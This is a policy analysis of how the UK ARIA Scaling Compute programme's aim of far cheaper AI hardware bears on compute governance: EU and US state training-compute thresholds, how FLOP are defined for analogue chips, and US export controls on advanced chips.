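# What ARIA's Scaling Compute programme implies for compute governance of frontier AI

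## ARIA's programme and why governments regulate computing power

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk scientific research. Its Scaling Compute programme aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. Governments have started to use that same hardware to regulate AI, an approach called compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power). Some laws attach duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and US export rules keep the best chips out of certain countries. Researchers have also proposed monitoring the large clusters of chips on which companies train their most capable ("frontier") models. Compute governance works, to the extent it does, because frontier AI needs a lot of expensive hardware that very few companies can make. ARIA hopes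 to reduce both the expense and the dependence on those few companies.

### The programme since 2023

The government set ARIA up in January 2023 and promised it £800m over several years. ARIA hires programme directors for fixed terms, and each picks a field and decides how to spend the money. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who had co-founded a cloud-computing company, chose AI hardware. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) argued that the old way of improving chips had become uneconomic. He also argued that much cheaper computation must be physically possible, because nature processes information far more efficiently than any computer. The programme opened in March 2024 with £42m (PublicTechnology, *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to ‘redefine’ computing*).

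That October ARIA named 12 projects. Two build software that predicts the cost and performance of hardware nobody has made yet, two work on moving data between chips, and eight test new ways of doing the computation itself. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) identifies the hardware cost of *training* large models as the target. Bramhavar had found that most AI hardware research went into inference (running a trained model), and he thought training was neglected.

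In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) pointed to two later changes in the field: OpenAI's reasoning models, which get better answers by running inference repeatedly, and the cheaper training methods found by the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the 12 teams whether to replace the cost target with an engineering measure such as operations per watt. They wanted to keep cost because, they argued, hardware specifications miss too much. ARIA also added a benchmarking project, which tracks what commercial hardware actually costs and runs until the programme ends in autumn 2027.

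The largest addition is the Scaling Inference Lab, a £50m testbed that a non-profit company, CommonAI, runs for ARIA. Every six months it is meant to produce a new rack of servers built around one unproven technology, and to compare that rack with commercial systems on real workloads. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes the first three clusters:

- one tries to get useful inference out of cheap and older GPUs, the standard AI chips, by passing work along a chain of them;
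- one mixes different kinds of chip and assigns each the work that suits it;
- one switches data between chips with light.

A fourth, with the Oxford company Lumai, does the computation itself optically. In June 2026 the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) added at least £20m for the Lab. ARIA now puts its own funding for the whole programme at nearly £100m.

With the Lab, the emphasis has shifted back towards inference, and ARIA now refers to the cost of "running large-scale AI" rather than the cost of training. This matters to regulators because cheaper training would affect a law that counts training operations much more directly than cheaper inference would. It is also unclear who will decide the emphasis. Bramhavar's term is ending, and ARIA is advertising for a Lab director on its *Scaling Compute* page, while a separate new programme director will develop further programmes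 in the same field.

### Multiplying with wires

Most of the computation in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, which consists of a huge number of small sums such as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. A digital chip stores each number as a string of ones and zeros, fetches it from memory and passes it through logic gates. One multiplication can use tens to hundreds of transistors.

Bramhavar's illustration does the same sum with resistors. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how readily it lets current through. A resistor with a conductance of 2 millisiemens therefore carries 8 milliamps at 4 volts, and one of 3 millisiemens carries 15 milliamps at 5 volts. Kirchhoff's law requires the current leaving a junction to equal the current entering it, so if the two wires join, the joined wire carries 23 milliamps, which is the answer to the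 sum. The resistors store the model's numbers and do the multiplication, and the junction does the addition. A grid of such wires multiplies a whole matrix at once.

A real ammeter, however, might read 22.8 or 23.3. Bramhavar cites projections that hardware like this could be more than a thousand times as efficient, but notes that its precision is limited. He is betting that it will be precise enough for AI, because digital chipmakers have already found that neural networks can run on quite low-precision numbers.

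Amdahl's law poses a less obvious difficulty. If a new chip can speed up only a fraction *x* of a computation, the whole can never run more than 1/(1 − *x*) times faster. Speeding up 90% of the work gives at most a factor of 10, and a factor of 1000 requires speeding up at least 99.9% of it. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) stresses this limit, although it is a sympathetic account that sets out the general case for chips that compute with physical processes (an ASIC is a chip built for one kind of job). Its co-authors include Bramhavar and several people at Normal Computing, a company ARIA funds.

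Few measured results exist so far. In June 2025, Normal Computing finished designing its CN101 chip, which uses electrical noise as part of the calculation, and the chip produced data in its first test that August. The thousandfold energy saving associated with the chip is a target on the company's roadmap. ARIA calls the test "only an early signal" in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far the approach will scale. Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs* page still describes the benchmarking as future work. Signaloid, another of the 12 teams, has also finished a chip design, with first samples due in the third quarter of 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Signaloid unveils new AI accelerator ASIC*.

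Researchers outside the programme have reported better results, but on narrower problems. Aifer and colleagues cite a machine that solved a type of optimisation problem with 1440 variables over 1000 times faster than ordinary processors. On larger problems, such prototypes often lose their advantage because loading the data and reading it back takes too long. None of these results measures the cost of training or running a large AI model, which is what ARIA's target is about.

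Investors and ministers are less cautious. Fractile, which ARIA funded to build analogue multiplication arrays, raised more than £500m in November 2026 at a valuation above £5bn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A month later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8m for Fractile, Lumai and a third chip company, OLIX. The government is buying early because the products are unproven, so the contracts are weak evidence about performance, but they make it more likely that some of this hardware will reach data centres.

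### The aims, and three ways of meeting them

Besides cutting cost a thousandfold, ARIA wants to "alleviate dependence on leading-edge chip manufacturing", meaning chipmaking with the smallest transistors, and to improve access to the technology. Bramhavar lists "diversifying the semiconductor supply chain" among the programme's overarching goals. Aifer and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, hope to "democratize access to AI" and worry about a few large corporations and governments holding all AI.

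ARIA does not discuss regulation or misuse in the thesis, the programme pages or the progress reports. Bramhavar comes closest when he remarks that a greater supply of compute will have "major economic, geopolitical, and societal implications", but he does not elaborate. The Hardware Plan does not discuss how cheap compute would affect AI regulation either. Its security funding is for protecting hardware from attack, and its passage on export controls offers British chip designers help with licences. Anyone linking the programme to compute governance therefore has to infer the connection from ARIA's targets and the texts of the rules.

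That inference depends heavily on which kind of hardware becomes cheap. ARIA could meet its target in at least three ways, which can overlap.

Better networking and cleverer use of ordinary GPUs would make digital computing cheaper without changing the technology much. The machines would still perform countable operations, and the newest chips would still come from the same few factories. A legal threshold based on the number of operations would therefore still work as a measure, but many more people could afford to cross it.

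ARIA favoured projects that use existing CMOS technology, the standard process for making silicon chips. Even the most advanced factories use CMOS, so this preference alone doesn't show that the chips could be made in older ones. But a circuit that gets its efficiency from physics has less need of the smallest transistors, which older factories can't make. A competitive AI chip from an older factory would weaken export controls most, because they depend on there being only a handful of suppliers.

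Conventional chips run on a clock and always give the same output for the same input. Aifer and colleagues describe devices that lack one or both of these properties, which makes it unclear what counts as an "operation". They give the example of a NOT gate, one of the simplest parts of a digital chip. As logic, it performs one operation per clock tick. Simulating its voltages over that tick may take millions of floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which laws count training compute), and simulating its transistors in full detail takes billions or even trillions. They use the example to show how much physical computation is wasted, but it also shows a difficulty for regulators, because the count depends on the level of description. The resistor grid is less of a problem because one can still count the multiplications it replaces. A chip whose noisy circuits drift towards an answer has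 no such obvious count. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* makes the related point that the standard measures become less comparable as designs move away from GPUs.

### How much a thousandfold is worth

Chips get cheaper without ARIA. The research group Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance, the computation a given sum of money buys, has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At 49% a year, a thousandfold improvement takes

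ln(1000) / ln(1.49) ≈ 17 years,

or 14 to 22 years across the interval. At a more pessimistic 30 to 40% a year it takes 20 to 26. Twelve quarters of data are a slim basis for a forecast that long, though a longer comparison agrees: Epoch AI finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, which over nine years is also roughly 49% a year. The figures use chips' peak performance on paper, and real workloads will differ. Still, Bramhavar's claim in 2023 that the old growth trajectory had "clearly ended" looks too strong, at least for AI chips.

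Counting from the thesis, ordinary progress would reach ARIA's target around 2041. If ARIA's devices arrived in 2033 at a thousandth of the 2023 cost, conventional chips would by then be about 54 times better value than in 2023. The new devices would still beat them by a factor of about 19, a very large commercial advantage. For compute governance, though, ARIA's success would mostly bring forward a problem that any rule with a fixed numerical threshold will face anyway. The exception is hardware that the rules' measures of computation don't capture, or that doesn't depend on the existing chip supply chain, because falling GPU prices alone would not create that problem.

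Hardware is also only part of the bill. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), chips and related equipment make up 47 to 64% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. Suppose hardware is 60%. Make it a thousand times cheaper and the developer still pays

0.40 + 0.60/1000 ≈ 0.40

of the original total, a saving of about 2.5 times. This is Amdahl's law again, with money in place of time. The range of 47 to 64% gives savings of 1.9 to 2.8 times.

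Compute for research and inference also makes up most of the expenses at three AI developers. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025, its share is about 70% at Anthropic, and 57% and 62% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. These shares include the cost of buildings and power as well as hardware. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

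This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a group that copies a published method skips most of the research staff and failed experiments, so most of its costs are hardware. If hardware were, for illustration, 95% of those costs, the total would fall to about a twentieth. The chips for a £100m training run would cost £100,000, and the copier's remaining obstacles would be data, skill and electricity.

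A frontier developer with far cheaper chips would also presumably spend the saving on training a far larger model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. At that pace, frontier training compute multiplies by a thousand every four years or so, mainly because developers spend more. Cheap hardware could therefore leave the leaders well ahead while letting many others reach the level the leaders have already passed, and a regulator would struggle to find those others.

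### Why regulators picked compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone who has the files can copy them. Waiting to regulate a model until a company deploys it is also risky, because a single copy runs on fairly little hardware and thieves can steal the model. Training a frontier model, however, takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, and four properties of those chips make them easier for governments to regulate.

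Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of them. Large-scale compute is *detectable* because the data centres are big and draw a lot of power. It is *excludable* because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip. It is *quantifiable* because officials can measure and verify how much of it someone has or has used. Its *supply chain is also concentrated*. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

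ARIA's aims affect some of these properties more than others. The programme conflicts directly with the governance case on supply chain concentration, because it aims to diversify supply. Detectability falls if a training run that once needed a power station's output fits in an ordinary building, although frontier runs may grow to use whatever power is available. Excludability is less vulnerable, because someone still has to make and ship even a cheap chip, but refusing to sell it achieves little once buyers have other suppliers. Computing power remains quantifiable however far prices fall, unless the hardware stops performing operations that officials can count.

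Sastry and colleagues anticipated part of this. They list hardware progress and better algorithms among the limits on what compute governance can do, and they concede that the supply chain could change. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing which technologies governments control.

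## Training-compute thresholds in law

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union and three US states have written training-compute thresholds into law. The lowest is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

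Developers can contest the presumption by arguing that their model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

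The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and several governments want a new one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amendments to the Act that took effect in July delayed other obligations but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force, so the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

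In the United States, President Biden's executive order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on taking office, but state law has kept the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500m.

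New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two tests. Developers that meet them must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

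### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

Cheaper hardware does not change the number of operations in a training run. A model that needs 2 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold whatever the chips cost, but cheaper chips allow more developers to afford to train it. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability, so a model can fall below the threshold even if it is as capable as one above it.

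The AI Act treats algorithmic and hardware progress alike. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms change how capable, and so how risky, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is, while cheaper hardware only changes who can build one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding.

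Heim and Koessler still think falling hardware prices are a reason to review the threshold, because a regulator could end up with more developers than it can supervise. But raising the threshold for that reason means accepting more risk, since the models that drop out of scope are no safer than before. As algorithms improve, a regulator can either lower the threshold to keep it at the same level of capability, which brings in many small developers, or raise it to spare them, which leaves more capable models out of scope.

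The cost of reaching each line is easy to estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish in a month. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the bill is $14m. Heim and Koessler put it at $7m in 2024, but they used a price of $1.80, which they call optimistic, and their total implies chips running at over 70% of peak.

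| Training compute | What the line triggers | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU's basic duties for general-purpose models | 70,000 | $140,000 | $140 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU's presumption of systemic risk | 7 million | $14m | $14,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's and New York's definition of a frontier model | 70 million | $140m | $140,000 |

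The last column is the extreme case because rent covers electricity and buildings as well as chips. If only the servers, about 60% of a data centre's cost, became a thousand times cheaper, the 10^25 run would still cost about $5.6m. The cost would approach $14,000 only if the new hardware also used far less energy and space. That is the hope for chips that compute with physics, but cleverer use of ordinary GPUs would not achieve it.

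The American revenue tests would exempt most newcomers from full regulation. In California, a start-up that trained a 10^26 model for $140,000 would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, because those duties apply regardless of revenue. It would need a safety framework only if it earned more than $500m a year, which very few newcomers would. Few companies would therefore be fully regulated, even as others trained a growing number of equally capable models.

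The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has no revenue test, so a university group that passed it for $14,000 and released its model in Europe would have to do the same kinds of evaluation as Google. At 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, the duties on copyright and training data could apply to someone who had spent $140. Many such people would presumably never hear of the rule.

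Thresholds set in money are more fragile than thresholds set in operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100m to train. On the figures above, a price fall of less than a third would have exempted a model trained with just over 10^26 operations.

### How many models will cross

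The number of models above the thresholds is rising quickly, independently of ARIA's programme. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number from the AI industry's projected total computing power. They assumed that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of another researcher's forecast (3.4) and the past growth of training compute (6.3). They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

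They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of that share. Finally, they ran the calculation 1000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the share that goes to the year's largest model.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81 (both ranges are 90% intervals). Its intervals also contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecasting model was fitted to data from those years.

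The latest reliable count is from April 2025, when Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens more models would exceed 10^25 within months, which is also consistent with the forecast but is not a count. Some of these models will never reach the European market, so the Act will not apply to them.

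The forecast assumes ordinary improvements in chips, which would cut costs by far less than a thousandfold. Historical counts give a rough idea of how many more models would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if hardware were much cheaper. By the end of 2023, four models in Epoch AI's database of notable models had passed 10^25 FLOP, and 54 had passed 10^23. If computing had been a hundred times cheaper and every developer had spent the same money, all 54 would have crossed the threshold. The true number would have been higher, because the database leaves out many smaller models.

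Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, with little change from 2025 to 2028. Such a rule would keep a regulator's workload steady even if hardware became very cheap, provided the leading developers spent the savings on larger training runs. But it would also release a model from scrutiny once the leaders were far enough ahead, whatever that model could do. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, proposes a compromise in which regulators and expert groups review the threshold at regular intervals.

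### What counts as an operation

All of these counts assume hardware that performs floating-point operations. Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* describes these as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which computers store in a form of scientific notation. An analogue chip computes with currents instead, so on a literal reading, a grid of resistors could train a large model while performing hardly any floating-point operations.

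A digital chip that worked only in integers would also fall outside the literal definition. California's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", covers such a chip but doesn't obviously cover computation done with currents. Heim and Koessler recommended that the EU write just "operations".

The European Commission (2025) is more flexible in its guidelines. It accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30% and counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. One of the two methods it suggests multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed in FLOP per second and the percentage of that speed achieved. An analogue chip has no natural peak speed in FLOP, so the regulator would depend on the manufacturer's claim about what digital work the chip replaces.

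The other method looks at the model instead of the chip. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens comes to almost exactly 10^25. The answer is the same whether transistors or resistors do the multiplying, so the guidance copes well with analogue chips that train ordinary neural networks. It isn't legally binding, however, and a developer could still take the literal definition to court.

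Probabilistic chips are harder to cover with a compute threshold. Developers might design new kinds of model to exploit the noise in these chips, and training might then not consist of the repeated passes through a network that the Commission's method counts. The Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but it would lose the automatic trigger that the threshold provides. CERRE (2025), a think tank, makes the related criticism that lawmakers departed from the Act's original, technologically neutral approach to definitions when they added compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

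### How long the leaders stay ahead

Even a threshold that counts compute correctly may only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz summarise a model of this process that they developed with Nicholas Brown. The model combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one measure, the AI performance that a given investment in compute buys. This measure can improve quickly. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

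Such improvements let more developers reach any given level of performance (the "access effect") and let those who keep spending the same amount reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore still discover new capabilities first, and others follow after a short "critical period". Heim and Pilz want governments to use that period to learn what is coming and prepare defences. In their view, supervising the biggest spenders remains worthwhile but doesn't stop the capabilities from spreading.

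The length of the critical period depends on how much less the followers spend. Suppose a follower spends a thousandth of what the leader does, hardware price-performance improves by 49% a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's usual estimate. The two together improve about 4.5-fold a year, so the follower matches the leader's present model after

ln(1000) / ln(4.5) ≈ 4.6 years.

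If a chip a thousand times cheaper reached everyone overnight, the follower could match that model immediately. A real chip would spread more slowly, and the largest companies would probably buy most of the early supply. In Heim and Pilz's basic model, by contrast, everyone benefits from new efficiency at the same time and nobody's spending changes. They acknowledge that leaders could extend their advantage by investing more or keeping their methods secret.

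Heim and Pilz also point out that the leader gains little once performance on a task approaches a ceiling. If a model is already good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a much better model elsewhere is reassuring only if it helps with defence. They think that could work in cybersecurity, but they worry that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

Algorithmic progress will probably undermine a fixed threshold sooner than ARIA's hardware would. At a rate of threefold a year, it reduces the compute needed for a given capability a thousandfold in about 6.3 years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, cites research in which better algorithms effectively double the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, the same reduction takes 7.5 years. Some estimates are as high as sixtyfold a year, at which the reduction would take less than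 two years. With ordinary progress in hardware, the price of a given amount of compute takes about 17 years to fall a thousandfold.

At the threefold rate, a developer in 2030 could match a 10^25 model from 2023 with about 10^22 operations, which is below even the EU's 10^23 threshold. It is less clear whether the law should still cover that model. The Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at the time. A 2023-level model would fall far short of that in 2030. A moving standard makes sense if the concern is unfamiliar capabilities, but not if a particular capability is dangerous no matter who has it.

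### Does training compute track risk?

Some critics think the thresholds were a poor measure from the start. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of its examples, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion. By the 6PD formula, Llama 3 also used less training compute, about a fifth of Falcon's. The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in size because Llama's developers used far more data.

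*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. A company's spending on AI research could determine whether it is covered. This avoids disputes over which models crossed a threshold, but a spending test has the same weakness as SB 1047's cost test. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, a developer could do far more training before its spending brought it under regulation.

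Defenders of thresholds concede much of the criticism. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but they admit that each correlation is loose. They therefore want to use the threshold only as a first filter, to identify which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. They would then use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, although size alone doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

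This is a good answer to Hooker, because a filter can be crude if the next stage is careful. But the answer depends on the filter catching few enough developers for the next stage to be affordable. Heim and Koessler list six advantages of training compute as a measure. One is that it tracks cost, so the rules fall on rich companies and spare start-ups and universities. A thousandfold fall in cost would largely remove that advantage. It would also weaken a second, which is that compute can be verified externally. Heim and Koessler expect companies that rent out computing power to help verify the counts, but a developer who can afford to own the machines doesn't need to rent. The other four advantages would mostly survive, because compute would still be easy to calculate, possible to estimate before training, hard to reduce without making the model worse, and related to capability.

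### Computation at the time of use

A training threshold also excludes the compute used to run a model. A single request needs very little, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the total for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Someone can accomplish more with a model below the threshold by letting it run for longer, as reasoning models do, or by running more copies, without changing its legal status.

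ARIA's recent emphasis on inference makes this gap more important. If running a model became a thousand times cheaper, a budget that now pays for one copy would pay for a thousand, but the model's training compute would stay the same.

Cheap inference could push some models towards the threshold, because developers also use inference to generate training data. If that data isn't public, the Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including samples the developer discards. But in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, the Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model. The smaller model can therefore inherit much of the larger one's ability while its own counted computation stays low.

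Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, which the Commission already considers when it designates a model. That would catch a popular model, but not one that a small group runs privately in thousands of copies.

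## Export controls on advanced chips

Export controls try to stop some developers from getting advanced hardware, whereas training thresholds regulate developers who already have it. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions depend on a legal definition of an advanced chip and on China's difficulty in making such chips itself. ARIA's programme could make that definition inadequate, but BIS can rewrite it. BIS could do much less if the programme led to a competitive chip that Chinese factories already know how to make.

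### What counts as an advanced chip

The definition is entry 3A090 on the US list of controlled goods. It relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula doubles the figure. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. The controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

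A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one large chip with several small ones. BIS therefore also controls data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is at least 5.92. A less strict category, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips. The think tank IFP describes the H100 as almost ten times over the US thresholds, which is consistent with a TPP threshold of 1,600.

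Performance density counts only the area of chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Most chipmakers adopted them at about the 16/14-nanometre generation.

A factory may not know what a customer's chip is for. In January 2025 BIS therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. They can rebut the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor limit is higher in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

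### The November 2026 rule

Since 2023 US suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies could still rent them. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

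An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out three main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
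- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the customer is headquartered in the US and the supplier files reports.
- The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The rule also gives factories fewer ways to rebut the 16/14-nanometre presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the data-centre controls, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

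### The threshold at a thousandth of the price

In H100s, the data-centre threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The chips cost about $20m at an assumed $26,000 each. They would take a little over a year to train a model with 10^25 FLOP at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, so the threshold leaves a Chinese customer with a useful but modest amount of computing.

At a thousandth of the price, the same 760 chips would cost $20,000. A small business could then exceed the threshold with a purchase too small to be considered a data centre today. A chipmaker might instead keep the price at $26,000 and make the chip a thousand times faster. The chip's TPP would then be 15.8 million, so a single chip would exceed the threshold. These chips would be easier to license, because there would be fewer to track, but also much easier to smuggle, so location checks built into chips would matter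 more.

The number of extra transactions needing licences would depend on how many small buyers appeared, but it could be very large, particularly in the five added countries, where the licence requirement doesn't start at 12,000,000 TPP. BIS expected the January 2025 factory rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year. A few thousand small companies in Singapore and Brazil, each ordering a box of chips, would produce many times that number.

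BIS could exempt small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, which cost roughly $44m now and would cost $44,000 at a thousandth of the price. An exemption of that size would save a lot of paperwork, but a Chinese company could set up many small customers and buy through them. Raising the limits as prices fall would also keep the paperwork manageable, but it would allow exports of computing power that BIS now considers dangerous.

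### Would the definition still fit?

An ordinary digital chip stays covered however cheap it gets, because the TPP formula doesn't include price. But 3A090 applies to each chip separately, and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab is trying to get useful work out of chains of cheap GPUs. Eleven chips with a TPP of 1,500 each have slightly more total TPP than one H100, yet each falls below every threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The extra electricity and networking currently make combining such chips an unattractive way to build a large system, but it will become more attractive if ARIA's project succeeds.

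The controls would cover chips from older factories less completely. A chip made with flat transistors still falls under the definition if its TPP reaches 4,800. If its TPP is 4,000, only the density tests could cover it, but they count no area on such a chip, so its density can't be calculated. The presumption at 16/14 nanometres doesn't apply to it either. This made sense when BIS wrote the rule, because an AI chip from an older factory was bound to be slow and power-hungry, but an analogue chip from such a factory might not be.

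The wording is harder to apply to analogue chips. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach the stated TPP, but it does not define a digital processing unit. A company could argue that its grid of resistors is not digital and that the few digital circuits around it are too slow to reach that TPP. BIS could answer that the formula adds up the performance of all processing units on the chip, and that its list of covered products includes "in-memory processors", which do arithmetic where they store the numbers. Some in-memory processors are entirely digital, though, so the list doesn't establish that analogue ones are covered.

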